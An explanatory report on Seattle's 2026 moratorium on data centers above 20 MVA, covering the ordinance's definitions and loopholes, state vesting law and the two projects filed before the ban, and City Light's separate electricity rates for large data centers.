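No official representative of a technology company spoke on 9 June, according to CoStar. A commercial real estate association sent someone to the May committee meeting, but only to support the bill on environmental appeals. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's national trade group, had lobbied elsewhere that spring, urging Governor Bob Ferguson to veto a bill repealing some of the industry's tax breaks.

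Companies may have decided that a one-year pause wasn't worth a public fight, especially since Amazon and Microsoft had no data centers in Seattle to protect. But their absence meant that the council heard little about what the city might lose. An opinion essay in The Seattle Times made that argument in August, after the vote, and accused the council of treating "our digital plumbing as Public Enemy Number One".

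### The demand for a permanent ban

Many of the activists wanted more than a pause. Sutton told Sundberg he would prefer to shut down hyperscale data centers everywhere, but would count a moratorium followed by strong standards as a significant win.

The organizers had asked for a moratorium rather than a ban partly for tactical reasons. According to The Guardian, they thought a moratorium would attract a larger coalition and might have the same result. Jones explained that if the AI boom collapsed during the year, the companies probably wouldn't build the data centers anyway. The risk was that demand would hold up and developers would return when the moratorium ended.

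Krieg described another worry, the "Seattle Process," a local name for what happens when the city responds to public pressure by setting up a study group and the proposal goes no further. In 2022, for example, the city convened a task force to find new taxes, and the council passed none of the taxes the task force listed. Jones wanted workers and environmental experts in any group that would help write the data center rules.

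The council held the public hearing on 15 July, after its vote, because it had passed the moratorium as an emergency measure, which it can do as long as it holds a hearing within 60 days. KIRO 7's *'Ban data centers entirely'* (2026) reported that nearly every speaker wanted to keep the restrictions, and some called for a permanent ban. One would have accepted data centers that paid for new renewable power and all the grid improvements they needed, and another wanted residents to help decide how much capacity to build. The council did not vote that day, and the moratorium continued unchanged.

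## What the ordinance bans and what it allows

For one year, Ordinance 127447 bars developers from applying to build data centers above 20 MVA anywhere in Seattle. They can still build smaller ones, and each data center that was already operating may add up to 20 MVA. Critics calculated that these expansions could add more demand than all five April proposals.

### The definition of a data center

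The council added a definition of "data center" to the city's land use code, in an alphabetical list of terms just ahead of "deck". Under the signed text, City of Seattle's *An ordinance relating to land use and zoning* (2026), a facility has to meet three tests:

- Its main use is running computers and network equipment that store and process data.
- Its capacity is more than 20 MVA.
- It generally needs uninterruptible power supplies, along with equipment such as cooling systems, backup power and batteries.

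An uninterruptible power supply keeps the servers running in the seconds between a power failure and the moment the generators start.

The main-use test excludes a hospital or factory that needs more than 20 MVA for other equipment. But the ban does cover large data centers that are accessory uses, meaning secondary to the main use of a property, and those that make up only part of a project. For example, it would cover a 25 MVA data center in the basement of an office tower.

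The backup-power test will seldom exclude a facility, because almost every commercial data center has batteries. Cryptocurrency mines may be an exception. Many have no batteries because they can shut down at short notice without losing much, so even a large one might fall outside the definition.

The capacity test is hard to apply because the council didn't specify whose capacity or which equipment counts. Data centers often install duplicate equipment in case some of it fails. Suppose a site never draws more than 15 MVA but has two 15 MVA transformers, one of them a spare. Its capacity could be counted as 15 MVA, below the threshold, or 30 MVA, well above it.

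Washington State Legislature's *Second Substitute House Bill 2515* (2026) avoided this problem because it measured a data center by its "maximum aggregate contract demand", the most power it may take under its contract with the utility. In Seattle, permit officials will have to decide what to count. The council did direct the Seattle Department of Construction and Inspections to add electrical capacity to its checklist for land use permits, so an application that omits the figure is incomplete.

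The moratorium has a 365-day limit, but the definition stays in the code until the council changes it. At the 20 May committee meeting, Lin said that the permanent rules would probably define very large data centers and smaller ones differently, according to City Council Transcripts.

### What developers can't do

The ordinance bans the "filing, acceptance, processing, or approval" of permit applications. Acceptance means the department finds an application complete, and processing means its staff review it. The ban on filing prevents developers from submitting applications during the year to be first in line when the moratorium ends. The ban on processing and approval raised the question of what should happen to applications already filed, which matters for two projects.

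The ban covers applications to establish or expand a data center, or to change a building's use to a data center. Without the change-of-use ban, a company such as Prologis might have converted an old warehouse. The council applied the ban in every zone, including industrial districts such as SoDo, where Equinix and Prologis had been considering sites.

The ordinance bans permit applications, so a company can still ask City Light to study how it would supply a site in Seattle. A company can also apply for permits in a neighboring city. Jones told Sundberg that 350 Seattle was interested in a county-wide ordinance for that reason.

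### The state law behind the moratorium

The council relied on RCW 36.70A.390, a 1992 state law that lets cities and counties adopt a moratorium before holding a public hearing. The Washington State Legislature's *Moratoria, interim zoning controls* (2023) lists the law's conditions, including its time limits. MRSC's *Development Regulations and Zoning*, a guide for Washington's local governments, gives the same limits.

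| State requirement | Seattle's moratorium |
|---|---|
| Six months at most, or up to a year with a work plan for related studies | 365 days, with a work plan |
| A public hearing within 60 days of adoption, if there was none before | Hearing on 15 July, 36 days after the vote |
| Findings of fact before the hearing or immediately after it | Findings included in the ordinance |
| A new hearing and new findings before each six-month renewal | Needed before 11 June 2027 if the council wants to renew |

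The work plan has a practical purpose, but it was also legally required for the moratorium to last beyond about 11 December 2026. One six-month renewal would extend the moratorium from June to December 2027.

Both the state law and the ordinance allow the Seattle City Council to renew the moratorium one or more times, and neither sets a maximum. In principle the council could keep renewing it for years, though a court might eventually doubt that it was temporary. The council's announcement of the vote understated this power by describing a possible extension of "an additional six months."

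The state law has some exceptions. For example, cities can't use it to keep emergency shelters out of zones that allow hotels. None of the exceptions applies to data centers.

The findings, which are the council's stated reasons for acting, include strain on the electricity and water systems, noise, heat and air pollution, and the need for time to write rules. The council also kept the finding that data centers contribute to economic growth, although two speakers had criticized it at the 20 May committee meeting.

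### The emergency and the skipped reviews

Seattle's ordinances normally take effect about a month after the mayor signs them. Under the city charter, an emergency ordinance takes effect as soon as the mayor approves it, but three-quarters of the council must vote for it. That is seven of the nine members, so the moratorium could have passed with two votes against it.

Declaring an emergency also let the council change the land use code without first holding the public hearing that city rules usually require. The council held that hearing in July. The comments that residents made at committee meetings in May and June did not count as the formal hearing.

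Washington's State Environmental Policy Act also generally requires a city to study the environmental effects of new land use rules before adopting them. The council used an exemption for urgent action, saying a full review would take too long to prevent "an imminent threat to public health and safety".

The moratorium was meant to protect the environment, but it skipped an environmental review, which would have given opponents a chance to delay it. At the 20 May meeting, the committee also discussed a separate bill to limit appeals against such reviews. Council staff had found about 25 appeals to the city's hearing examiner over ten years. Dismissal was the most common outcome and took between one and four months. Cases that the examiner heard in full before upholding the city's decision took an average of 285 days. Lin complained that one person, anywhere in the world, could hold up the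 council for a month or two just by filing an appeal.

"Imminent threat" is a strong description of a few inquiries, none of which had led to a request for electrical service. The more immediate risk was that companies would file under the old rules before the ban took effect, because Washington's vesting rule holds a project to the laws in force when its developer files a complete application. The council had announced its plans on 30 April, almost six weeks before the ban took effect, which left companies plenty of time to file.

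The exemption covers only what the council called the "interim prohibition". Permanent zoning rules will presumably need a review of their own.

### How 10 megawatts became 20 MVA

When the Seattle City Council announced the moratorium on 30 April, it gave no minimum size. The Seattle Mayor's Office followed a day later with a version that set a 10 MW minimum, and by 20 May the bill had a threshold of 20 MVA.

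Councilmember Rinck asked at that day's meeting how the city had arrived at its definition. Lin answered that the sponsors had largely taken the 20 MW threshold from a bill in the last state legislative session so that Seattle could work with the state and other cities. "It's going to be difficult if we all have different definitions," Lin said, adding that the council had needed something quickly.

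Seattle took its threshold from that bill, House Bill 2515, after it had failed without reaching a vote on the Senate floor. Using the same number could still help if legislators revive the bill in 2027.

The two definitions differ slightly. The state bill covered data centers with a contract for 20 MW or more, while Seattle's ordinance covers those with a capacity of more than 20 MVA, or about 19 MW. A site with a capacity of 20.5 MVA and a contract for all the power it could use, about 19.5 MW, would fall under Seattle's ordinance but not the state bill.

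Lin did not explain why the council did not choose the mayor's figure. The mayor's office probably got it from City Light, which was then preparing its large-load policy and later set the policy's threshold at 10 MVA. As a result, Seattle has one threshold for a large data center in zoning and a lower one for electricity.

The difference probably didn't affect the original proposals, which averaged 74 MW. It matters more for medium-sized projects, because a developer can now build a 15 MVA data center that the mayor's version would have stopped.

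A council staff member told Rinck that the aim was to cover projects large enough to justify a year of study, but not smaller ones. A threshold of 10 MW would also have exempted most ordinary colocation sites. The data centers in the Tukwila park average 5 to 7 MW each, so a developer could have built another of typical size under either threshold. The case for 20 MVA therefore depends mostly on consistency with the state, which has no such law yet.

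### New data centers below the threshold

An example of a smaller project came within about a week of the vote. Hoodline's *Starbucks HQ Plans Small Server Room as Seattle Slams Brakes* (2026), which summarizes a report in the Puget Sound Business Journal, describes an application to put a data center inside Starbucks Center, the company's headquarters in SoDo. The applicant was Colossus Data Center Advisors, a firm that helps plan data center sites.

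Hoodline gave no capacity for the project but called it small and compact. If it needs no more than 20 MVA, which seems very likely for a server room in an office complex, the moratorium doesn't apply and the city will review it under the ordinary rules. It doesn't matter whether the servers are for Starbucks or other companies, or whether they run AI.

Hoodline also described the threshold as 20 MVA of "uninterrupted power", which is slightly wrong. The ordinance counts a site's whole capacity, including equipment without battery backup. The ban would still apply to a data center with 25 MVA of capacity but battery backup for only 15 MVA.

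The council didn't limit how many small data centers developers may build. In its findings, the council warned about the "combined and cumulative impacts" of large electrical loads, but the threshold applies to each facility separately. The moratorium wouldn't stop developers from building five new data centers of 20 MVA each, which together would need up to 95 MW, more than the average April proposal.

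### Could one owner split a large project?

A developer who wants 60 MVA might try to build three 20 MVA data centers next to one another and apply for each separately. The ordinance doesn't expressly forbid this. Its definition applies to a "facility", but the council didn't define that word or explain when several buildings count as one.

Seattle borrowed its number from House Bill 2515 but left out a protection in the bill. The bill counted buildings on adjoining properties as a single facility if they had the same owner or were under common control, even if a public road ran between them. Under that rule, the three buildings would have counted as one 60 MVA data center.

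Utilities have dealt with the same problem. Snohomish PUD, City Light's northern neighbor, treats a phased project as one electrical load when deciding whether its rules for large customers apply.

Splitting a project would still be risky in Seattle. City officials could reasonably decide that three buildings with the same owner, cooling plant and electrical substation are one facility, whatever the applications call them. The developer might then lose months disputing the decision, and would have spent money on designs the city couldn't approve until the moratorium ended. Splitting would also be easier for a colocation company, which can divide its customers among buildings, than for a company training a large AI model, which wants its processors close together.

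The council could remove most of the uncertainty by adding the state bill's definition of a facility to the permanent rules.

### The allowance for existing sites

The council's land use committee amended the moratorium on 3 June, six days before the final vote. According to City Cast Seattle's *Council Votes on Data Center Ban Today, Wilson Activates Stadium Cameras* (2026), a description of a local podcast episode, the "last-minute amendment" allowed existing data centers to apply for up to 20 MW of additional power. The final ordinance gives the limit in MVA rather than MW. The amendment is in the ordinance itself, not in the accompanying resolution as Krieg reported, so permit officials have to follow it.

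Sites of any size can qualify, but they must have been operating on 11 June 2026. Without the amendment, a 15 MVA site could have added only 5 MVA before meeting the ordinance's definition of a data center. It can now expand to 35 MVA.

| Project | During the moratorium |
|---|---|
| New 20 MVA data center | May apply |
| New 21 MVA data center | Banned |
| Warehouse converted into a 30 MVA data center | Banned |
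| 6 MVA site, operating on 11 June, growing to 26 MVA | May apply |
| The same site growing to 27 MVA | Banned |
| 10 MVA site that opens after 11 June, growing to 25 MVA | Banned |

An existing small site can therefore become larger than any new data center, which favors companies that already have a site. Equinix, for instance, can't apply for a data center above 20 MVA in SoDo, but it could apply to expand its existing operation in the Westin Building downtown.

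The missing definition of "facility" matters here too. In the Westin Building, Equinix and DataBank have to share 20 MVA of growth if the whole building is one facility, but they can add 20 MVA each if each company's space is a separate facility.

It is also unclear whether a site may use the allowance twice, because the limit applies to "an application to expand" and the council didn't limit each site to one application. The council almost certainly meant 20 MVA per site in total, and officials would probably read it that way, but a lawyer could argue otherwise.

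The council wrote in its findings that it wanted to support the data needs of existing businesses, government agencies, healthcare facilities and schools, and to respect owners' existing investments. The city has data needs of its own, including those of its 911 center. The amendment also matched what Lin had been saying since before the bill existed. In an interview for FOX 13 Seattle's *Who pays for AI?*, Lin said the target was a new generation of "mega data centers," not the smaller facilities already operating in Seattle.

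350 Seattle opposed the amendment, which Jones thought undermined much of the moratorium. The Guardian reported that activists wanted the council to narrow the amendment before the final vote by naming the kinds of data centers that could expand, such as those supporting emergency calls and healthcare. The council left it open to every existing site, so a data center may add 20 MVA for any purpose, including running chatbots.

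The activists were right that the council's reasons justify a narrower exemption than the one it adopted. But the exemption they proposed would have been hard to enforce, because a colocation site may rent space to a hospital, a bank and an AI startup at the same time, and its tenants change. The city would have had to decide how much essential work a site needed to qualify, and then check that the work continued. A lower limit, such as 5 MVA per site, would have been simpler and still let most sites grow.

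### Testing the 600 MVA estimate

The best-known criticism of the allowance is a calculation. Krieg credited it to Adam Willems, a journalist who had covered the moratorium for The Guardian and described a "doomsday scenario" on the City Cast podcast. GeekWire reported that roughly 30 existing data centers could each expand by 20 MVA, which gives:

30 sites × 20 MVA = 600 MVA

At a power factor of 0.95, that is 570 MW, or about half of City Light's average load. Krieg treated the 600 as megawatts and called it almost twice the 369 MW that companies had proposed in April. The converted figure is about one and a half times as much.

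The multiplication is correct, but 30 is probably the wrong number of sites. The council's April announcement placed all 30 in the city, while Sundberg placed them in the Seattle area. The ordinance mentions only "several" data centers in Seattle. The count of 30 probably includes the 18 in the Tukwila park, where the moratorium doesn't apply. Counting only the other 12 sites lowers the maximum to 240 MVA, or 228 MW, which is less than the companies had proposed.

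Even that would require every site to expand as far as it could. If Seattle's data centers are about as large as those in Tukwila, adding 20 MVA would roughly quadruple the size of a typical one. Many downtown sites are in shared buildings, where space for more generators, transformers and cooling equipment is hard to find. Floor space for servers is less of an obstacle than it used to be, because AI servers use far more power in the same area, but they also need more cooling.

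Getting electricity from Seattle City Light is a bigger obstacle. A permit to expand a building doesn't guarantee power, and the utility already expects shortages by 2030. Under its large-load policy, which applies to expansions of 10 MVA or more, City Light will provide service only once the necessary power supply and infrastructure are in place. The customer must pay for that infrastructure and use less electricity when demand peaks. These terms would make it slow and expensive for many sites to expand by 20 MVA at once.

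A site could avoid them by adding slightly less than 10 MVA. The table compares the possibilities, with those expansions rounded up to 10 MVA.

| Sites that expand | Added by each | Total | Share of the 369 MW proposed in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 MVA | 570 MW | 154% |
| 30 | Just under 10 MVA | 285 MW | 77% |
| 12 | 20 MVA | 228 MW | 62% |
| 12 | Just under 10 MVA | 114 MW | 31% |

The 600 MVA estimate is best understood as the most the ordinance could permit if all 30 sites were in Seattle and each used the allowance once. It is a poor guide to what owners will build, but the critics were right that the allowance is generous. Even if only four sites used it in full, they would add 76 MW, slightly more than the average data center proposed in April.

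## Two data centers filed before the ban

Developers of two large data centers, a six-story building downtown and a nine-story one in SoDo, filed before the moratorium. Together the two would add nearly 100 MW at peak demand, Krieg reported in October 2026, citing The Seattle Times. That is about 9% of City Light's average load and more than a quarter of the 369 MW that caused the outcry in April.

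### 301 Virginia Street

Digital Realty, a real estate investment trust in Austin, Texas, has more than 300 data centers worldwide. It filed its plans for the downtown building on 29 May, eleven days before the council's vote. According to GeekWire, the data center would take up four of the six floors, with a lab, offices and shops in the rest of the building. The company would demolish a former Bed Bath & Beyond store that now houses Cannonball Arts, an art gallery and music venue. Demolition and construction should begin in 2027, according to *Digital Realty Plans New Data Center in Seattle, Washington* (Oladimeji, 2026).

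A company spokesperson called the project "a highly connected, network-dense facility, not an AI data center". The location supports that description, since the site is a few blocks from the Westin Building, where many internet networks meet. Digital Realty already runs a data center in that building, and its waste heat warms Amazon's offices. But the permit filings describe a colocation data center, according to KIRO 7's *Data center planned for downtown Seattle in spite of looming moratorium* (2026), so the tenants would decide what to run on their servers. Whether a facility is an AI data center has no legal effect under the moratorium.

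In early June the company said it was still working out how much power the building would need. Krieg reported that the building is large enough that the moratorium would have blocked it, which means it would need at least 19 MW. That would leave no more than about 81 MW for the SoDo project.

Oladimeji gave the building's size as 58,000 square feet. If that is the whole building, 19 MW is about 330 watts per square foot, more than twice the likely figure for the SoDo project. Operators usually need such high power density for AI processors. But the 58,000 square feet may cover only part of the building, so this is weak evidence against the company's description.

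The site may already have a data center. *Why the new Bed Bath & Beyond data center plan* (2026), a story in Seattle's Daily Journal of Commerce (DJC), described the May filing as a proposal to alter an existing underground data center on the same block. Clise Properties owns the whole block, according to DJC's *Proposed 301 Virginia data center gains more detail, with public meeting ahead* (2026). If the underground data center was operating on 11 June and the city counts the new building as an expansion of it, Digital Realty could add up to 20 MVA even if it had not filed before the ban.

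The people KIRO 7 interviewed about the plan were much less hostile than those who testified to the council. They said they were fine with the building as long as it was eco-friendly, and one wanted the city to find a new place for the arts venue.

### The SoDo project

The larger project is at 3625 First Avenue South, just south of the Spokane Street Viaduct. The Carlyle Group, an investment firm, bought the 4.6-acre property, then a cold-storage site, for $22 million about five years ago and later demolished the buildings. In the last week of April, PacLand, a civil engineering firm, filed plans for a four-story data center in three buildings on the site, on behalf of a client it didn't name. Miller reported a nominal value of $220 million and a size of 266,000 to 320,000 square feet.

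Miller (2026) reported on 22 June, in *Duwamish area data center plan doubles in size*, that the project had nearly doubled in size and that Carlyle was the company proposing it.

This is almost certainly the nine-story SoDo data center that Krieg described as exempt, although she gave no address. The location fits, and PacLand filed the plans well before the ban. An increase from four stories to nine would also explain how the project could double in size on the same land. No other large data center in SoDo is known to have entered the permit process in time.

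It is unclear who would use the building, though this could be one of the two SoDo sites that Equinix and Prologis were considering.

Miller reported the larger version eleven days after the ban took effect. If Carlyle revised its plans after the ban, the city could have treated the bigger project as a new application, which the moratorium would have blocked. Krieg reported that the nine-story version can proceed, which suggests that Carlyle revised the plans in time or that the city accepted the change.

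### How vesting works

Vesting locks in the laws that apply to a project. In most states, developers are protected from new rules only once they have a permit and have spent a lot of money relying on it, but Washington protects them as soon as they apply for a permit.

Washington's courts created this rule and the legislature later made it a statute, as the state Court of Appeals explained in *Potala Vill. Kirkland, LLC v. City of Kirkland*. Under the statute, RCW 19.27.095(1), a city must judge a project by the zoning and other land use laws in force when the developer filed a "valid and fully complete building permit application". If a developer files one on 1 June and the city bans that kind of building on 11 June, the city must still review the application under the old rules, even if the review takes two years.

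The filing date counts, even if the city takes weeks to confirm that the application was complete. City of Anacortes' *19.20.070 Vesting*, part of another Washington city's code, states this explicitly, but adds that applications for site plans, which show a property's layout, do not vest on filing.

The outcome of a case can therefore depend on the type of application. In *Potala*, a developer had applied for a shoreline development permit but not a building permit when the city of Kirkland imposed a moratorium. The court ruled that the shoreline application didn't protect the project from the new zoning rules.

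A large building in Seattle usually needs two permits. A master use permit approves the use of the land and the basic design, and a building permit approves the construction. The city's vesting rule is in section 23.76.026 of its municipal code. The version that the Court of Appeals quoted in *Erickson & Associates, Inc. v. McLerran* (1993) fixed the rules for both permits when the developer filed a complete building permit application. Before then, new zoning laws could still apply to a project with a pending master use permit.

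Erickson, a developer, argued that applying for a master use permit should be enough. The Washington Supreme Court upheld Seattle's rule in a 1994 opinion by Justice Johnson.

That version of the rule would probably not have protected 301 Virginia Street. Digital Realty was still assessing the building's power needs, so it is unlikely to have finished its electrical plans and filed a complete building permit application by 11 June. The SoDo project probably lacked a complete application too, because it was still changing size that month.

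But Seattle later added an earlier cutoff for projects that go through design review, in which the city examines a building's appearance and how it fits its surroundings. Such a project can be held to the rules in force when the developer files a complete application for the first stage of design review, provided the developer applies for the master use permit soon afterward. Both projects may have qualified this way, but it is unclear which of their filings the city relied on.

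### Why the ban on "processing" didn't stop them

The ordinance bars the city from accepting, processing or approving applications. On its own, this wording would seem to halt every large data center already under review, and GeekWire reported in early June that it was unclear whether the ban would apply to Digital Realty.

The moratorium is a land use law, and the city has to review a vested project under the land use laws in force on its vesting date. The moratorium didn't exist then, so it doesn't apply to the project. A city ordinance can't take away a right that state law gives, so the word "processing" has no effect on a vested application.

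The ban on processing still matters for projects that had not vested. If a developer had filed an incomplete application on 10 June, for example, the ban would stop the city from helping to complete it over the summer.

Vesting protects a project from new zoning, but it probably doesn't protect the developer from new electricity prices or contract terms, which aren't land use laws. Both projects would still need power from City Light under its large-load policy.

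### What opponents can still get

350 Seattle has moved its campaign to the permit process. The group can't make the city apply the moratorium to a vested project, but it can ask for a more thorough environmental review. A city can still set conditions on a vested project under the State Environmental Policy Act, as the Anacortes code also states.

The Seattle Department of Construction and Inspections (SDCI) first has to decide whether the downtown building is likely to cause significant environmental harm. If not, it issues a determination of non-significance, and the project avoids a full environmental impact statement. If SDCI expects significant harm, the developer has to pay for that statement, which is a much longer study. Either way, SDCI may require changes to reduce effects such as generator noise.

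SDCI held an online public meeting on the building in October, almost certainly on the evening of Tuesday 20 October. DJC's *Meeting on data center downtown* (2026) reported on 5 October that SDCI had scheduled it for later that month. Krieg gave the date as "Tuesday Oct. 17", but 17 October was a Saturday. She published her story on Tuesday 20 October and urged readers to join the meeting at 5 p.m. on Tuesday.

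People who missed the meeting may still have been able to comment. In a notice about a different project, SDCI (2025) said it could consider comments received after the deadline if they were relevant to its review.

Opponents may also be able to appeal the eventual permit decision. The City of Seattle lists certain master use permit decisions among the cases for its Hearing Examiner, an official who hears appeals against city departments. The bill to limit environmental appeals, which the council discussed at the same time as the moratorium, wouldn't change this because it covers appeals against land use laws and the city's long-term plan, not appeals over individual buildings.

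According to City Council Transcripts, a staff member at the May meeting on that bill said an environmental appeal can proceed only if the person filing it shows a connection to the decision and a possibility of harm. A neighbor worried about generator noise would have an easier time showing this than someone across the city who objects to AI.

The most realistic result is a delay or a somewhat better building. Washington cities can reject a project on environmental grounds, but generally only if it would cause serious harm that no reasonable condition could prevent. That would be hard to show for a six-story building in a downtown that already has several data centers. The SoDo project is larger and would use more power, so opponents may have a stronger case against it.

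As of early December 2026, SDCI does not appear to have announced whether it will require more environmental review of 301 Virginia Street. Neither project is known to have received its permits or to have withdrawn.

### Did six weeks' notice invite the filings?

Digital Realty filed 29 days after the Seattle City Council announced the moratorium and ten days after the council introduced the bill. The company must have known about the proposed ban, which local news had covered widely. The Seattle Times (2026) had also reported by early May that City Light was drafting new terms for large data centers and might require them to find their own power. Digital Realty probably didn't invent the project in response to the moratorium, because it takes longer than a month to choose a site, agree terms with its owner and design a six-story building. DJC also described it as "also an old plan" in a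 June headline. The announcement more likely prompted the company to file sooner.

In the SoDo case, by contrast, PacLand filed about ten days after Mayor Wilson said the city was exploring a moratorium and shortly before the council's announcement. Miller wrote on 29 April that filing early could be a way to avoid a ban or to prepare a legal challenge to one.

The council could have acted sooner. The bill took 23 days to go from introduction to the mayor's signature. If the council had introduced it on 30 April and kept the same pace, Wilson would have signed it around 23 May, six days before Digital Realty filed. But Digital Realty might then have filed earlier too.

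A faster vote would have been less likely to stop the SoDo project than the other one. If the April filing was enough to vest the SoDo project, the council would have had to pass the ban within days of the mayor's first statement to stop it. If the project vested through a later filing, an earlier ban might have stopped it too.

Moving faster would have cut into the time councilmembers used to settle on a threshold and hear from residents, and even in late May they were unsure how to define a data center. They could have avoided part of the problem by waiting to announce the moratorium until they had a bill ready, but thousands of people were demanding a response.

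Courts have worried for decades about builders rushing to obtain permits before a zoning change. In *Erickson*, the Court of Appeals cited *Hull v. Hunt*, an older case that discussed the problem. Requiring a complete building permit application discourages this because the detailed plans are expensive. An earlier vesting date, such as one based on design review, makes it cheaper for builders to secure the old zoning rules.

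### Could the city have studied data centers without a pause?

The opinion essay in The Seattle Times argued that the city's studies "could proceed without halting a single application". In that view, the council could have kept accepting applications during the studies and written new rules when the results came in.

The main reply is that under vesting, the new rules wouldn't apply to projects filed during the study. Developers would know that restrictions were coming and have a year to file first. This risk was real, since developers filed two large projects in the eight weeks between the mayor's first statement and the ban.

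Councilmember Rinck made a related argument on 20 May. She said the council probably still lacked answers to many of the questions she had asked at an earlier meeting, and she praised the sponsors for pausing first to give the city time to learn how to regulate data centers.

How good the reply is depends on the rule. The essay suggested four alternatives to a moratorium, and vesting affects them differently.

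| Alternative in the essay | Would it apply to a project that vested during the study? |
|---|---|
| Electricity rates that cover the full cost of service | Very likely, because rates aren't land use laws |
| Water-use standards | Probably not if they are building rules; probably yes if they are conditions of water service |
| Limits on where data centers can go | No |
| Noise limits | Probably yes if they apply to all equipment in use; no if they are zoning rules for new buildings |

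The essay is mostly right about electricity, which was the biggest concern in April. City Light could have written its new terms while the city kept accepting applications, as long as the utility signed no contracts on the old terms. But the essay is wrong about location, because if the city concludes that data centers don't belong on scarce industrial land, it can't apply that conclusion to a project that has already vested there.

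The two cases are also imperfect evidence of what would have happened without a pause. Both developers filed when a ban seemed possible or likely, and might have waited if the city had only announced a study. Vesting early would also be of little use to a company that couldn't get 50 MW from City Light, because it would have the right to build a data center but not the electricity to run it.

The law the council used for the moratorium also allows interim zoning controls, which are temporary rules that apply while a city writes permanent ones. Seattle could have let large data centers apply if they met strict interim limits on noise, water and location. Developers who filed during the study would then have vested under those limits instead of the old code. But the council would have had to write the limits before it had the studies, and it couldn't have tightened them later for projects that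 had already vested.

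## What large data centers must pay for electricity

In July 2026, about six weeks after the moratorium began, the Seattle City Council approved separate electricity terms for large data centers. City Light's large-load policy covers any data center that requests 10 MVA or more of new or expanded service. It must pay a higher rate than other customers, take financial responsibility for the infrastructure it needs, and wait until City Light has enough power to supply it. Unlike the moratorium, the policy applies outside Seattle and has no end date.

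### How one customer can raise everyone's bills

City Light doesn't aim to make a profit, so it sets its rates to cover its costs. The formula is in Seattle City Light's *2027-2032 Strategic Plan Financial Forecast*:

average rate = revenue requirement ÷ retail sales

City Light's revenue requirement, the amount it has to collect from its customers, is $1,203 million in 2026. It expects to sell them 8,989 gigawatt-hours (GWh) that year, each equal to 1,000 MWh, so the average rate is 13.4 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh).

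A new customer increases both the utility's costs and its sales. The average rate falls if serving that customer costs less than 13.4 cents per kWh and rises if it costs more. In *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, Burgess (2026) argued that rates should fall when sales grow more than costs. He warned that some utilities prevent this by calculating rates from current costs and old, lower sales figures.

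New power costs City Light much more than its existing supply. In 2026 the utility pays Bonneville about 4 cents per kWh, or 5.7 cents including all the transmission it buys from the agency. By 2032 it expects to spend about $240 million a year on new wind, solar, batteries and transmission. If these supply an average of 276 MW, as the utility plans, they will cost about 10 cents per kWh.

Suppose, in round numbers, that existing customers use 9,000 GWh a year, which costs the utility 5 cents per kWh. A new data center adds 500 GWh, about what an average-sized April proposal would use, and the utility buys the extra power at 10 cents per kWh. Under average pricing, everyone pays the same blended price for power, while under a separate rate the data center pays for the new supply.

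| | Before the data center | Average pricing | Separate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost of power | $450 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Price for existing customers | 5.00¢ | 5.26¢ | 5.00¢ |
| Price for the data center | – | 5.26¢ | 10.00¢ |
| Existing customers pay | $450 million | $473.7 million | $450 million |
| Data center pays | – | $26.3 million | $50 million |

With average pricing, existing customers would pay $23.7 million a year toward the data center's power. A typical City Light household would pay about $18 a year more, or $1.50 a month. If all five April proposals had gone ahead and run at 80% of their maximum, the increase per household would be about $74 a year by the same calculation.

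The example covers only the power. The data center would also help pay for the utility's lines, offices and staff, most of which existing customers would otherwise fund alone. To offset the $23.7 million, it would have to pay 4.7 cents per kWh more than the delivery costs it caused. This is possible, and it is why data centers can lower bills in some places. City Light expects them to raise bills in Seattle, but it does not appear to have published a calculation.

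Other customers also face a risk if the data center leaves. Suppose City Light borrows $100 million to build a substation and lines for it. With 30-year bonds at 5% interest, the terms the utility assumes in its forecast, City Light would owe about $6.5 million a year. If the data center closed after ten years, the utility would still owe $130 million in payments, and there might be no other customer who needs the equipment in that location.

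The power contracts could cost even more. If City Light had committed to buying 500 GWh a year at 10 cents per kWh and could resell it for only 5 cents, it would lose $25 million a year. It could make money when market prices were high, but households would carry the risk.

### The July 2026 policy

Seattle City Light describes four terms for the data centers the policy covers:

- They belong to a new rate class, with higher rates that reflect the incremental cost of serving them, meaning the cost of buying and delivering the additional power.
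- They must sign a service agreement that makes them fully responsible for infrastructure and related costs "for the life of the contract".
- They join a queue, and get service only when the necessary power supply and infrastructure are in place.
- They must invest in conservation and in ways to cut their use when demand peaks.

Seattle City Light previously grouped its business customers by size alone. Those with a maximum monthly demand of 10,000 kW or more were in the "High Demand" class, according to the utility's *Time of Use Rate Coming Soon*. The new policy has nearly the same threshold, 10 MVA (about 9,500 kW), but applies only to data centers. A factory of the same size would still pay the ordinary High Demand rate.

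The threshold is low by national standards. Utilities publish their prices and terms in tariffs, and as of November 2025, 40% of approved large-load tariffs and 79% of proposed ones had thresholds above 20 MW, according to *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariffs and Rate Design Across the U.S.* (2026). Research from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that both the number of large-load tariffs and their average threshold had risen sharply since early 2025, according to Martucci's *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (2026).

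City Light's public description doesn't mention exit fees or upfront payments, though the service agreement may include them. A longer agreement would protect other customers better. A 15-year agreement, for example, would leave half the payments on a 30-year bond uncovered unless the customer had to pay off the rest before leaving.

The queue may be the strictest of the four terms. City Light already expects to fall short of its reliability standard by 2030, so a developer willing to pay any price could still have to wait years for power.

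Requiring large customers to cut their use at peak times is also a change, since the existing program for Seattle City Light's largest customers is voluntary, according to the utility's *Strategic Plan 2027-2032*. Mandatory cuts would help most during a cold snap, when power is scarce and expensive, but City Light hasn't explained how deep or frequent the cuts would be. Some data centers might respond by running their diesel generators, which would relieve the grid but pollute the neighborhood.

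### How much higher is the rate?

The prices are in the rate ordinance. Seattle Channel, the city's television station, lists it as Council Bill 121231 on a committee agenda for 17 June. In its explanations of the policy, City Light says the data center rate is higher than other customers' rates but gives no figure.

If the rate covers the full cost of new supply, at 10 cents per kWh, a data center using 500 GWh a year would pay $50 million a year for power, plus delivery charges. The 10-cent figure is an estimate from City Light's spending plans, not the price in the ordinance.

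A separate customer class doesn't have to be expensive, so the price matters more than whether the class exists. Tacoma, south of Seattle, also has a city-owned utility. Tacoma Power's *New Large Load Service Under 10 aMW* (2025) lists prices for new customers with a contract for at least 8 MW. They pay 3.93 cents per kWh for power, plus $7.15 a month for each kilowatt of demand. For a customer running at 80% of its maximum, the total is about 5.2 cents per kWh before delivery. Tacoma may have cheaper power available than Seattle.

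City Light defends its higher rate as fair. Staff told the utility's review panel in April that new large customers should not benefit from decades of investment in dams and other infrastructure because "it's not fair and it's not right", according to Seattle City Light's minutes.

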